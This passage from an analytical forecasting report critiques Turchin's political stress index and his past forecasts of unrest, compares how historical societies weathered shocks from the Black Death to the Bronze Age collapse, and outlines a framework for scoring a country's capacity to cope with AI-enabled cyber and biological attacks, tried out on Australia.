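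The fall in wages has little effect by itself. If the relative wage fell to 0.8 and elite numbers stayed the same, hardship would rise by 25%, but each member of the elite would be 20% richer and so under less pressure to compete. These effects nearly cancel out, so the index would rise by only 4%. Growth in elite numbers has a much larger effect because e appears twice in the formula, directly and through average income. A 30% larger elite raises the index by 69%. In this formula, low pay therefore raises the index mainly years later, by increasing the number of elites.

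The index has no natural units. A 4.7-fold rise is relative to the country's own past and doesn't mean that a crisis is 4.7 times as likely.

### How well the inputs measure the pressures

Turchin calculates the elite component from wages, so it isn't independent evidence of pressure, and an error in the wage data affects two of the three components. He checked his simulation, in which the elite share roughly tripled after 1980, against data on wealth. From 1983 to 2007, the share of American households worth more than $1 million in 1995 dollars rose from 2.9% to 6.3%, and the share worth more than $5 million rose from 0.29% to 1.26%. The first share about doubled and the second more than quadrupled, so his estimate falls between them. The match is loose because the size of the increase depends on the cutoff, and with a cutoff of $10 million it was fivefold.

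He also cites growing competition for office. The number of candidates for the House of Representatives rose by 54% between 2000 and 2010. But the 2010 field was unusually crowded, and in 2012 the number was 39% above its 2000 level.

Researchers can avoid the simulation where they have better data. *Political Stress Index of Poland* (Stachowiak and Pasek, 2025) uses present-day figures directly for the elite component. Turchin's *Age of Discord II* uses the size of the largest fortunes, the cost of elite education and polarisation in Congress for American history back to 1780. Having several measures helps if they agree, but it also gives a researcher more freedom to choose among them. In *The Structural-Demographic State of America*, Turchin (2025) says he found data on about 40 measures for his 2016 book, *Ages of Discord*.

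The wage data are better, and Turchin tried to explain them too. American real wages stopped growing in the late 1970s while GDP per head kept rising. In his regression for 1927–2012, GDP per head alone accounted for 73% of the variation in wages. Adding the balance between the demand for labour and its supply raised this to 93%, and adding the minimum wage raised it to 98%. He used the minimum wage as a stand-in for attitudes to workers' pay, including employers' willingness to deal with unions. But the minimum wage is a wage set by politicians, so the model is partly using one measure of pay to explain another. Series with strong trends also tend to fit one another well, whatever the cause.

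Turchin expected demand for labour to stagnate until about 2020, partly because of the Kondratiev cycle, a long wave in economic growth that many economists doubt exists. Instead, American unemployment fell below 4% in 2018. A later fall in demand for labour, such as the one some people expect from AI, would enter his model through the same variable.

National debt is a crude measure of a state's finances because it ignores interest rates. A debt of 100% of GDP at 1% interest costs 1% of GDP a year, while a debt of 60% at 5% costs 3%. Turchin acknowledges that the United States has borrowed very cheaply, but argues that low trust could make lenders lose confidence suddenly.

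### The 2010 forecast

In early 2010, the journal *Nature* asked scientists for their forecasts for the next decade. Turchin predicted growing instability in the United States and western Europe, and later wrote that his model's results for the United States had scared him. *Nature* had room for only a very short article, so he published the model's details later.

The forecast went against the recent trend. According to Turchin and Korotayev, violent unrest in the major Western countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years. The psychologist Steven Pinker was then writing *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, in which he argued that violence had fallen over both the long and short run.

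Turchin and Korotayev assessed the forecast in 2020, using an archive's yearly counts of anti-government demonstrations and riots in each country. In the United States, both became about ten times as frequent after 2010, and the United Kingdom had a similar rise. Unrest also increased in France, Italy and Spain. Turchin and Korotayev concluded that the forecast had been accurate. Their data ended in 2018, before the pandemic and the protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

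The main weakness of this assessment is that the 2010 forecast didn't say what would count as instability. Turchin and Korotayev chose the measure ten years later and then used it to score Turchin's own forecast. They chose it because revolutions and purges are too rare in mature democracies to show a trend. Their data and code are public, so others can check the work.

Still, the choice made a large difference. Riots dominated the American unrest of the 1960s, but after 2010 peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots. A decade of marches is a real change, though it could also be a sign that citizens were using their rights. By the Political Instability Task Force's definitions, no period of instability began in any of the five countries between 2010 and 2018.

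The counts may also have shifted because newspapers changed how thoroughly they reported protests. Turchin and Korotayev compared the archive with a second database and found similar broad trends, but their comparison ended in 2010, so it could not have detected a later change in reporting.

The index and American unrest also often moved in different directions before 2010. The riots of the late 1960s came more than a decade before the index began to rise. The index then rose for thirty years while unrest stayed low. Even if pressure takes time to produce unrest, a lag of up to thirty years would make the index a poor guide to any particular decade.

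Turchin's own explanation is a second cycle of about 50 years, which peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970 and was due to peak again around 2020. He and Korotayev write that the 2010 forecast did not use this cycle. But in a 2018 blog post, Turchin gave it as one reason to expect a peak in the early 2020s, though a less important one than the structural pressures. If the cycle helped set the date, the forecast's success is weaker evidence for the index.

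Even a clean success would have been only modest evidence for the theory. If the theory implied a 90% chance of rising unrest, and a forecaster unaware of it would have said 50%, then a rise would multiply the odds in favour of the theory by 1.8. Someone who had been 50% confident in the theory should then be 64% confident. The update should be smaller if unrest was so low in 2010 that it was likely to rise anyway.

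### The 2017 forecast

Turchin's next forecast was much easier to test. In January 2017, after several people challenged him to give numbers, *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s* predicted that the United States would have more than 100 violent political events and more than 5 deaths per million people over five years. An event counts only if somebody dies. Turchin wrote that the theory was wrong if violence did not exceed these thresholds by 2025.

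In *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction*, Turchin (2026) reports that the latest five-year total had just passed 100 events, and he considers the forecast fulfilled. He doesn't mention the threshold for deaths.

Political violence did not reach that threshold, so the forecast failed by the rule he set in 2017. Seshat's *US Political Violence Database*, which his team maintains, lists 100 events between October 2020 and July 2025, with 353 deaths. This is about 1 death per million people, a fifth of what he predicted.

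He did give reasons in advance for treating deaths with caution. Doctors now save many gunshot victims who would have died a century ago, and a single attack like the Oklahoma City bombing can dominate a five-year total. But better medicine also lowers the number of events, because the count excludes attacks with no deaths. And he used both events and deaths because large attacks are unpredictable.

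The number of events is less clear-cut than it looks, for several reasons:

- **The period.** Turchin did not say which five years he meant, and a reader of Turchin's blog asked him whether it was 2016–2020 or 2018–2022. The database lists 97 events from January 2021 to July 2025, and one shooting in Jacksonville, Florida, seems to appear twice.
- **Missing events.** Seshat describes the list for 2010–2025 as unfinished. It stops before the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, which the Stimson Center's *Is America Headed for Revolution?* (2025) discusses. A complete count for 2021–2025 would probably pass 100.
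- **Better records.** Many recent entries come from modern projects that track violence systematically. Turchin built the earlier part of the database from older collections and newspaper archives, which may have missed more small events. Some of the apparent rise since 1970 could come from this difference.

The type of violence matters more than any of these. Of the 100 events, 86 are coded as terrorism and 5 as riots. The database defines terrorism as an attempt by one or a few people to kill many members of a social category, which can be the people at a school or workplace. The terrorism events include the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, and shootings by people at their own workplaces. Many readers would not call these political violence.

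This also made the forecast less bold than it seemed. A commenter on Turchin's 2017 post estimated from a separate list that about 70 mass shootings were already happening every five years. If that was right, mass shootings alone had brought the total most of the way to 100 before the forecast began.

Turchin accepts that individuals rather than groups commit most of the current violence, and has written about possible reasons. His theory might explain this violence if hardship and blocked ambitions push isolated people towards murder. But the theory is mainly about groups that organise against a state, and mass shootings may have other causes, such as easy access to guns and imitation of earlier attackers.

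Survey results give a different impression again. UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026) reports that Americans' willingness to kill for a political cause fell slightly between 2024 and 2025, while the share expecting a civil war rose slightly. One year is too short to test a theory about decades, but these attitudes are worth tracking alongside the deaths.

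### Whether to multiply the pressures

Turchin multiplies the three components together and presents this as an assumption. A sensible argument for it is that the pressures may be dangerous mainly in combination. A state with sound finances can keep angry workers in check, and ambitious elites have few followers when workers are content.

But because the components are multiplied together, the whole index is close to zero if any one of them is. The United States had paid off its national debt by 1835, so the full formula would have given a stress level of zero that year, a quarter of a century before the Civil War. Turchin's model of the period avoids this by holding the state component constant, because the country had no fiscal crisis. That was reasonable, but it means the worst political violence in American history occurred without one of the theory's three pressures.

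In that model, the index reached its lowest point around 1830, began rising after 1840 and rose sharply in the 1850s, just before the war. It covers wages and elites in four northeastern states and has no term for slavery, the issue over which the southern states seceded. Slavery had divided the country for decades, so the index could still help to explain why the conflict turned violent when it did, but the spread of slavery into new western territories could also explain the timing.

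Multiplication also gives the most influence to whichever variable changes fastest. A 10% rise in debt raises the index as much as a 10% rise in the share of people in their twenties, but debt can double within a decade and that share can't. This is why the state component dominated the worked example. The theory doesn't require these weights. If the formula used the square root of debt, the index in the example would rise 3.6-fold instead of 4.7-fold. If it averaged the changes in the three components instead of multiplying them, the index would rise 1.8-fold.

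For this reason, Turchin uses the index to follow changes within one country. Comparing levels between countries would be risky. Japan's government, for example, owes more than twice the country's annual output, so Japan would score far higher than a less indebted country with the same wages, elites and level of trust.

### Rival explanations

Turchin and Korotayev describe the rise in unrest after 2010 as remarkably similar in the five Western countries, even though their earlier peaks came at different times. They treat this similarity as support for the theory, but all five countries could have been reacting to something they shared, such as the 2008 financial crisis, the spending cuts that followed or the spread of social media. The Arab uprisings of 2011 may also have inspired protesters elsewhere.

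They concede that the index leaves out foreign influences, such as revolutions abroad and jumps in world food prices, and that modern countries are too closely connected to be independent cases. They had full models only for the United States and the United Kingdom. *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability in the United Kingdom after 1960* (Ortmans, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2017) presented the British model when much of the decade was over. Nobody had calculated the index for France, Italy or Spain, so it's unclear whether pressure had risen there. A better test would have included countries with a low or falling index, to see whether they stayed calmer.

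In *Using AI to model future societal instability*, Zeng, Blank and Schroeder offer a rival forecast that leaves out elites and education. It is based on projections of the working-age share of the population and the ratio of government revenue to spending. They argue that ageing countries will have to spend more on pensions and health care, with fewer taxpayers to fund them. They expect social tensions in the United States, Sweden and India, rather than the political crisis that Turchin predicts, and the worst problems in China, where the working-age share peaked in 2010 and may fall by 15 percentage points by 2050.

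Both models predict trouble with state finances, so we can't use rising debt to tell which is right. They differ more over ageing. Ageing lowers the PSI because it leaves fewer people in their twenties, but in Zeng and colleagues' model it is the source of the trouble. Zeng and colleagues also disagree with Turchin about the past. They suggest, for example, that Western populism grew out of the end of the post-war boom in the 1970s and 1980s, which would make a surplus of elites less important.

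Some critics doubt that elite overproduction explains much today. Turchin's *Work on Structural-Demographic Theory* lists a *Le Monde* article from October 2026 in which sociologists object to using the idea to explain young French people's anger. In the same article, Turchin opposes restricting access to universities, though some readers might see that as the obvious remedy.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) raises another fair doubt, about whether Turchin's theory of farming societies applies to modern America. In the original version, population grows until land runs short, and famine, disease and war then reduce it. Modern America isn't short of farmland. Turchin replies that different causes can lead to the same oversupply of labour, and for the late twentieth century he names the baby boom, immigration, globalisation and the entry of more women into paid work. This is plausible,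 but a theory that allows for so many causes is harder to prove wrong.

Goldstone's later work gives the theory mixed support. The Task Force model links factionalism to a higher risk of instability, which fits the theory's emphasis on conflict between elites, but inequality and urbanisation were not useful predictors in the model.

Turchin and Korotayev's strongest reply is the historical record. They list detailed studies of about twenty crises, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt, and report that the data support the theory. They acknowledge that the earliest tests were partly circular, because Goldstone had used some of the same cases to develop the theory, but later studies used new data.

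Almost all of these studies start from a known crisis, so, like the Pueblo and Neolithic studies, they can't show how often the warning would have been a false alarm. Britain in the 1830s and 1840s is a partial exception, because the Chartists' mass protests did not lead to revolution. Hoyer and colleagues also note that researchers measure the pressures differently in different societies, for example by using access to farmland where few people worked for wages. Some flexibility is unavoidable, but a researcher who already knows that a crisis occurred may favor the measure that rose before it.

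*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) simulates Europe, Asia and North Africa from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE and reproduces much of the historical pattern in the number, size and duration of states. In the simulation, civil war breaks out when a region's warrior elite reaches 85% of the number the region can support. Bennett built this mechanism into the model, so the result shows only that elite overproduction could have caused the pattern.

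### Japan and the twelve new forecasts

The best way to settle these arguments is to make more forecasts, and some are in progress. *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan* (Orlandi and Turchin, 2025) calculates a version of the index for Japan from the 1990s onwards and projects it to 2050. Orlandi and Turchin plan to check the results after ten years.

Japan is a useful test because it combines very high public debt with little unrest. But the study projects several scenarios, with and without government intervention, and any of them could turn out to be right. The forecast will therefore be hard to score unless Orlandi and Turchin say how likely each scenario is and what it rules out. The wider theory is also hard to score. In 2017, Turchin wrote that failure to reach his thresholds would prove the theory wrong. By 2026, he was saying that the prediction holds only if no unexpected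 event disrupts it.

He is also preparing models for twelve present-day countries and plans to publish a forecast for each. In *Empirically Testing and Refining Structural Demographic Theory*, Turchin and Hoyer (2023) invite other researchers to do the same for as many countries as possible. They expect the theory to fail in many ways and hope to learn from its errors.

Twelve forecasts could be much more informative than one. If each were no better than a coin toss, at least ten would come true only about 2% of the time. This assumes the countries are independent, but a worldwide wave of protest could make twelve predictions of rising unrest come true together. The forecasts would be more convincing if Turchin's team ranked the countries from most to least at risk and predicted that some would become calmer. The team should also specify in advance the measure of unrest and the exact years,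 and have someone else score the forecasts.

Forecasters can't yet use the index to calculate a probability for a question like the one about Peru. Someone would first have to calculate the index in the same way for many countries over many years, then count how often instability began after each level. Until then, a forecaster who finds falling relative wages, a crowded elite and rising debt in Peru has reason to raise the estimate a little above the base rate, but no formula for how much.

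## Comparing how past societies came through the same shock

Turchin's index tracks pressure within one country, but it can't show how much that pressure matters when a drought or an invasion arrives. Historians study this by comparing how different societies fared after the same shock and asking which earlier differences could explain the results.

### Holding the shock constant

In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out what he called the method of difference. If two cases are alike in every condition but one, and an outcome occurs in only one of them, the differing condition is at least part of the cause. No two societies are that alike, so historians look for societies that suffered roughly equal shocks and argue about which of their differences mattered. Those differences must predate the shock, because an empty treasury in the third year of a famine may be a result of the famine.

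The Black Death reached Egypt in 1347 and England in 1348. *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024) reports that English workers gained wealth and rights, while Egypt's rulers mostly responded with repression. *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026) reports that Egypt's Mamluk government spent heavily on monuments instead of relief, and that civil war and the sultan's assassination followed.

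England and Egypt fared differently after the plague, but the contrast is less clear than it looks, and the choices of their elites may explain only part of it. England's rulers also tried to hold workers down, and in 1351 Parliament ordered them to accept their pre-plague wages. Egypt suffered major floods as well as plague, and its farming needed many workers to maintain canals and dykes, so the same death rate could do more damage there. Egypt's Mamluk state also lasted until 1517, when the Ottomans conquered it.

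### The end of the Late Bronze Age

In the fourteenth and thirteenth centuries BC, the kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean and the Near East were in regular contact with one another. Many of them fell within a few decades of 1200 BC. *1177 B.C.*, by the archaeologist Eric Cline (2016), is named after the year in which Egypt fought off raiders known as the Sea Peoples. His later book, *After 1177 B.C.*, compares how eight societies fared over the following centuries. Five of them show the range of outcomes.

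| Society | Before the collapse | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hittites | An inland empire in what is now Turkey, dependent on rain for its grain | The empire ended, though small Neo-Hittite states kept some of its culture |
| Mycenaeans | Kingdoms in Greece, run from palaces | The palaces and their system of writing disappeared |
| Egypt | A unified kingdom watered by the Nile | The state survived the raids but lost its empire and declined |
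| Assyria | An inland kingdom in northern Mesopotamia | It held out longer than most, shrank, and recovered sooner |
| Phoenicians | Trading cities on the coast of Lebanon, subject to Egypt | The cities survived, became independent and expanded their trade |

*After 1177 BC*, in The Past, explains that Cline compares these societies' resilience using Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports on recent disasters. He also uses Holling's later idea of the adaptive cycle, in which systems grow, become rigid, break down and reorganise. He concludes that a society can survive a collapse if it copes, adapts or transforms. In those terms, Egypt coped, Assyria adapted and the Phoenicians transformed themselves.

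Egypt is hard to classify because the answer depends on the date chosen. Hoyer and colleagues count its New Kingdom among the states that survived the shock, but the publisher's account of *1177 B.C.* describes a victory so costly that Egypt soon declined. The New Kingdom ended around 1070 BC, so Egypt would count as a survivor in 1150 BC but might not in 1050 BC. For the Mycenaeans, the outcome looks better over a longer period. Cline suspects that the recovery in Greece eventually led to its Archaic and Classical periods, according to Science News' *‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended*.

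### What the shock was

Scholars disagree about what brought the kingdoms down. They have proposed drought, famine, earthquakes, raids by the Sea Peoples, internal revolts and the breakdown of trade, and many favour some combination. A 2023 study by Sturt Manning and colleagues found a severe drought in Anatolia around 1198–1196 BC, close to when the Hittite empire fell. Hunger may also have driven some of the Sea Peoples to move, so the drought and the raids may not have been separate causes.

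A change in climate can coincide with a change in a society without causing it. Plunkett and Swindles (2022) warn in *Bucking the trend* that most records of past climate are too coarse to link with particular historical events, yet researchers still infer causes from apparent coincidences. They used volcanic ash layers of known date to align the climate record with the history of land use at a remote upland site in the north of Ireland. People had kept living there through the climate swings of the past thousand years, even though it seemed like a place they would abandon when conditions worsened.

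The five societies also faced different shocks. The Nile depends on rain that falls far to the south, so a drought in Anatolia would not necessarily have reduced Egypt's harvest, and Assyria was far from any coast the Sea Peoples could raid. The Hittites and Mycenaeans lay to the north and west of the three societies that came through. They may have been hit harder without being any more fragile.

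Comparing close neighbours reduces this problem. Ugarit was a rich port on the Syrian coast, less than 200 kilometres north of the Phoenician city of Byblos. Attackers burned it in the early twelfth century BC and nobody rebuilt it, while Byblos, Sidon and Tyre survived. One difference before the attack was that Ugarit was subject to the Hittites and the Phoenician cities to Egypt. In a surviving letter, Ugarit's king complains that enemy ships are burning his towns while his troops are in Hittite territory and his own ships are off Lycia, in southwestern Turkey. So Ugarit may have fallen because it had committed its forces to an ally that was also in trouble. A forecaster could look for this kind of dependence before a shock.

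With so few cases, a historian can almost always find some trait that seems to explain which societies survived. Suppose each of the five societies has an even chance of having a given trait. The chance that the trait perfectly separates the two that fell from the three that survived is 1 in 16. This counts both directions, because a historian could use a trait such as strong central government to explain either survival or collapse. A historian who considers 20 unrelated traits has a better than 70% chance of finding at least one perfect match.

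### A database of 168 crises

The team behind Seshat built the Crisis Database (CrisisDB) to study more than a handful of famous cases. They define a crisis as a period of high stress in which unrest, failing institutions or political instability seem to be higher than about 50 years earlier and rising. FJehn reports that they consulted specialists and the historical literature, collected 250 cases from the Bronze Age to the early twentieth century, and kept the 168 with enough information. They recorded whether each crisis led to outcomes such as civil war, an epidemic, the killing of a ruler or the break-up of the state. The severity score is the number of outcomes that occurred, out of 15 in the current version.

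The crises had a median length of 22 years, but some lasted less than a year and others more than 200. About half involved a civil war. Only about 5%, or around eight cases, ended in some kind of collapse, which is too few to learn much about which crises end that way.

In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) found that the outcomes were uncorrelated with one another and largely unpredictable. Knowing that a crisis included a civil war, for example, did not help predict whether it also included an epidemic. In a 2024 draft, they list a state's territory, its religion, the size of its administration and how recently it existed among the traits that failed to predict outcomes. But these are broad traits that change slowly. They did not test whether falling wages or growing competition for elite positions in the decades before a crisis would have predicted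 outcomes better.

If the outcomes are unrelated, the severity score is hard to interpret. A crisis with an epidemic and an assassination gets the same score as one with a civil war and the break-up of the state. Forecasters should therefore estimate the chance of each outcome separately instead of predicting a "severe crisis".

Most crises in the database led to no reform, and FJehn reports no correlation between a crisis's severity and the amount of reform. Reform followed 65% of crises that included a revolution and 23% of the rest. Some of that gap may arise because governments already open to change are easier to overthrow, or because new rulers rewrite the laws to suit themselves.

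### Policies that went with milder crises

In their 2026 brief, Hoyer and colleagues draw lessons from four crises that ended fairly mildly: early Republican Rome, England in the Chartist period, Russia under Alexander II and the United States in the Progressive Era. They recommend that governments reduce inequality, build up their ability to tax and administer, and persuade the rich and powerful to give up some privileges early.

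Rome's aristocrats and its other citizens were in conflict from 494 to 287 BC. The conflict began when ordinary Romans withdrew to a hill outside the city to protest debts, rents and military service. Nearly every bout of unrest brought a concession, such as land for poor farmers, debt relief, an end to enslavement for debt, or tribunes to represent ordinary citizens. In the United States, the federal government mediated a coal strike in 1902, gave injured railway workers a way to seek compensation in 1908, and introduced an income tax soon afterwards. Workers' relative wages began to recover before the country entered the First World War, so the war can't explain the whole improvement.

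Hoyer and colleagues also give a gloomier explanation in *Crises Averted*. All four states had gained extra resources by conquering territory in the decades before their crises, an approach a modern government can't copy. Rome could settle poor citizens on captured land, and almost constant war gave its aristocrats a reason to keep their soldiers loyal. The four societies may also have faced less pressure to begin with. The researchers can't rule this out because they did not calculate the full stress index for each case.

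Choosing cases by their mild outcomes leaves out societies that reformed and broke down anyway. *Crises Averted* mentions two in a footnote. Bourbon France lowered grain prices during shortages, and Qing China let more candidates pass its civil service examinations without creating more posts. Hoyer and colleagues call these stop-gap measures and distinguish them from the broad reforms in their four main cases. The distinction is reasonable, but it is much easier to draw once the outcome is known. Even broad reform delayed revolution in Russia by only about half a century.

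Some of the measures that may have helped were also unjust. The brief lists changes to university admissions among the American reforms, and *Crises Averted* explains that universities tightened their standards largely on class and ethnic grounds. Excluding people in this way may have limited the number of would-be elites.

### Whether frequent downturns make societies tougher

*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, by Philip Riris and colleagues (2024), covers 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. Like the Neolithic study, it uses radiocarbon dates as a stand-in for population. A downturn is a period when the curve of dates falls well below the growth predicted by a simple model. The typical downturn lasted 98 years.

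If b is the population index at the start of a downturn, x its lowest point and e its value at the end, the two measures are

resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

Resistance is 1 if the population doesn't fall at all and 0 if it disappears. Resilience is 1 if the population recovers fully and 0 if it doesn't recover at all. For example, a population that falls from 100 to 60 and then recovers to 90 has a resistance of 0.43 and a resilience of 0.6.

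Populations with more frequent downturns had higher resistance and resilience. Frequency accounted for 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% in resilience. The kind of disturbance, whether environmental, cultural or mixed, made no significant difference. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than most other groups. Riris and colleagues suggest that downturns gave people a chance to learn about their land and strengthen their networks for sharing knowledge.

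The study's measure of frequency may have produced much of this result. It divides each downturn's number in the region's sequence by the length of that same downturn. A region's third downturn therefore gets a frequency of 60 per thousand years if it lasts 50 years, but only 10 if it lasts 300. Short downturns are also likely to be shallower, because the population has less time to fall. If the 50-year downturn cuts the population by 10% and the 300-year one cuts it by half, their resistance scores are 0.82 and 0.33. The population with the short downturn then appears both more frequently disturbed and more resistant, even if both regions had the same number of earlier downturns.

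A better test would count the downturns in the thousand years before each new one. It would also include populations that never had a downturn, since the researchers excluded studies that reported none. Until someone does this, the finding is a weak reason to lower the estimated risk for a country with a turbulent past. The finding also conflicts with the Task Force's list, which includes repeated episodes of instability in several countries, including Peru.

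### Tainter on complexity

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter offered a general explanation for why societies lose resilience. Societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, soldiers, specialists and public works. They tend to use the easiest solutions first, so each addition takes more resources and brings less benefit, while the old ones still need upkeep. Eventually maintenance takes nearly all of a society's resources, leaving little to deal with a shock. Some of its people may then be better off without the state.

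An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose C units of complexity bring a society benefits of 20√C and cost 1 each. A society with 25 units has benefits of 100 and costs of 25, leaving a surplus of 75. A society with 225 units has benefits of 300 and costs of 225, so its surplus is also 75. If a drought cuts benefits by a quarter, the simpler society's surplus falls to 50 and the more complex society's falls to zero.

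A forecaster who accepts this account should measure what extra spending achieves. Useful data series include the share of the budget spent on maintenance, debt interest and pensions, and the cost of each additional year of life expectancy or kilometre of working road. The size of the state is a poor substitute for these, because a large government may still get good returns.

FJehn thinks Tainter's theory has held up well, partly because crises in CrisisDB were slightly more severe in the second half of a state's life. That pattern is weak support, because almost any theory of decline predicts it, including those based on inequality or worn-out soil. States with more complex administrations also carried out fewer reforms, as Tainter might expect. But the size of the administration did not predict how a crisis turned out, which counts against his theory.

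### Kemp on inequality and extraction

In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) blames societal collapse on domination, drawing on a database of more than 440 societal lifespans over the past 5,000 years. He argues that farming made people dependent on "lootable" resources such as grain, which rulers can seize and store, and that elites then take more and more. Publishers Weekly summarises his view as saying that out-of-control oligarchy has caused societies to break down throughout history. Dahl (2025), in *Societal Collapse*, says the book treats rising inequality as a main symptom and precursor of collapse.

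A forecaster using Kemp's account would look at the share of wealth and income at the top, how much rulers take, how few people hold power, and how easily everyone else can leave. In Peru, that forecaster would look at who receives the income from copper mining, while one using Tainter's account would give more weight to what the country gets for its spending on administration.

Kemp found that states last 326 years on average, and the largest only 155, according to the Kirkus review of *Goliath's Curse*. If the annual risk were constant, those averages would imply about a 3% chance of ending within a decade for a typical state and 6% for one of the largest. Large territory did not predict the outcomes of crises in CrisisDB, but that can be consistent with Kemp's finding, which is about how long states last rather than how badly their crises go.

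Evidence from Mexico and Central America supports Kemp. Hoyer and colleagues' 2023 paper shows that among 26 settlements from before the Spanish conquest, those with more shared public infrastructure tended to stay at their height for longer. This conflicts with a simple version of Tainter's theory, since plazas, temples and waterworks all add complexity. But settlements that lasted longer also had more time to build them, which could partly explain the pattern.

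Researchers disagree about whether inequality is itself the cause. An article published by Philea (2023), an association of European foundations, argues from CrisisDB that inequality is only a reliable proxy, and that the drivers are falling living standards and an oversupply of elites. But Hoyer and colleagues' 2026 brief, which uses the same database, puts reducing inequality first. When the rich are pulling ahead but ordinary people's incomes are also growing, Kemp's account implies rising danger, while the Philea article implies much less danger as long as there are enough elite positions. The Task Force found that inequality did not improve its forecasts, which is some evidence against its being a direct cause, at least of instability within two years.

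Evidence from the Late Bronze Age can't settle the dispute between Tainter and Kemp. Mycenaean palaces kept detailed accounts of wool, bronze and labour, so either the burden of complexity or the fragility of a system built on extraction could explain their fall. Egypt was also bureaucratic and very unequal, yet it outlasted them. More informative cases would be complex societies with little inequality, which are at greater risk on Tainter's account than on Kemp's, and simple societies in which a few families take most of the harvest, which are at greater risk on Kemp's.

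### Hindsight, missing records and linked cases

Clay tablets from the Mycenaean palace at Pylos list men posted to watch the coast. Because the palace burned soon afterwards, some historians have read the list as preparation for an attack, while others think it was routine. The fire preserved the tablets by baking the clay, so those that survive come from the palace's last months, and there are no lists from quiet years to compare them with. A forecaster can reduce hindsight bias by asking what else the same evidence would have suggested to someone who didn't know about the fire.

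The survival of records affects which societies look successful. The Phoenicians wrote mostly on papyrus, which has rotted, so historians rely heavily on outsiders' accounts of them. Crises that never became serious are even harder to find because, as Resilience points out in an article on averted crises, events that did not happen can't leave a big mark in history. CrisisDB is therefore likely to overstate how often pressure leads to violence, especially in early periods with few documents.

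People who code historical cases while knowing the outcome may look harder for problems in societies that collapsed. In Seshat's *Crisis consequences*, the record for Cahokia, a city near modern St. Louis, lists strained resources, political stress, floods and droughts. It also includes disease as a possible contributor, without definitive evidence, so a coder has to judge whether to count it. Knowing that the city was empty by the end of the thirteenth century could tempt the coder to do so. One remedy is to have one group extract facts dated before the crisis and remove the names, then have a second group score them. Any historian would still recognise Rome, but the method could work for a list of grain reserves and tax rates.

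Cases may also have influenced one another. Cline calls the main powers of the Late Bronze Age an "ancient G8" in Big Think's *The late Bronze Age was the last time our world was this connected*, because they were all in contact with one another. The fall of one kingdom could cut off its neighbours' metal or grain. To adjust for such links when estimating an average outcome, statisticians count n cases whose outcomes have an average correlation of r as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent cases. If r is 0.5, Cline's eight societies count as fewer than two independent cases.

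Some societies gained from their neighbours' misfortune. The Phoenicians may have prospered partly because Ugarit, a competing port, was gone. If so, copying Phoenician institutions would not have saved every city on the coast, because the cities could not all have taken over one another's trade.

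## Scoring a country's capacity to cope with AI shocks

Historians can compare England and Egypt after the Black Death because both countries left records. Forecasters have no such record for a biological attack planned with AI's help, and AI-assisted cyberattacks are too recent to show how well different countries recover from them. Forecasters therefore measure the conditions that they think produce recovery, such as hospital beds, security staff and stocks of medicine. The link between these conditions and recovery from AI shocks is still mostly theory, whereas fire inspectors who count exits and test sprinklers can rely on records of many fires in which these saved lives.

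Existing AI rankings don't measure how well a country can cope with AI shocks. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, for example, measures how ready a country is to adopt AI, and covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) gives the index's 2023 scores as 0.77 for the United States, 0.70 for France and 0.64 for China. Fast adoption may bring better defences, but it also leaves a country with more systems that can fail.

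### Vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to assess a country's resilience to AI risks. It defines three qualities that should affect how a shock turns out and chooses measurable indicators for each. Vulnerability is the set of background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm. Coping capacity is the ability to respond to a shock and recover from it. Adaptive capacity is the ability to reduce later shocks, and it includes lasting changes that some researchers call "transformative capacity".

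Their prototype covers the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical or biological attacks. These are some of its indicators:

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on online services; number and severity of past attacks | Hospital beds per head; infant mortality; population density; presence of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident response centres; number of security specialists; how widely organisations install software fixes | Emergency plans; stockpiles of medicines; trained first responders |
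| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards for critical infrastructure | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term planning; sharing of information about threats |

National income, tax revenue, the government's control of its territory, democracy and peace count towards vulnerability to both kinds of attack.

Vulnerability and coping capacity overlap. Hospital beds, for example, count as a measure of vulnerability, although hospitals also treat the victims of an attack. Gandhi and colleagues considered separating the two by defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society did not respond, but decided this would be too hard to measure.

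Some of the indicators are also rough. The number of developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, stands in for the number of cybersecurity specialists. Most programmers don't work in security, and a raw count favours countries with large populations. Internet use is ambiguous because it gives attackers more targets, but countries where nearly everyone is online also tend to be rich enough to defend themselves.

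The prototype leaves out the risk of people losing control of an AI system. Gandhi and colleagues thought researchers had not yet defined this risk well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it.

### The trial on Australia

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using government publications, academic studies and international indices. They did not calculate an overall score. Some of the figures they collected come with a comparison and some don't:

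| Measure | Australia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5 | 4.6 (OECD average) |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 live births | 3.2 | 4.0 (OECD average) |
| Businesses that had a cyber incident | 30.5% | 19.5% (OECD average) |
| People who use the internet | 97.1% | None |
| Government bodies that met required security practices | 15% | None |
| Planning for health emergencies | 66.7% | 15th in the world |

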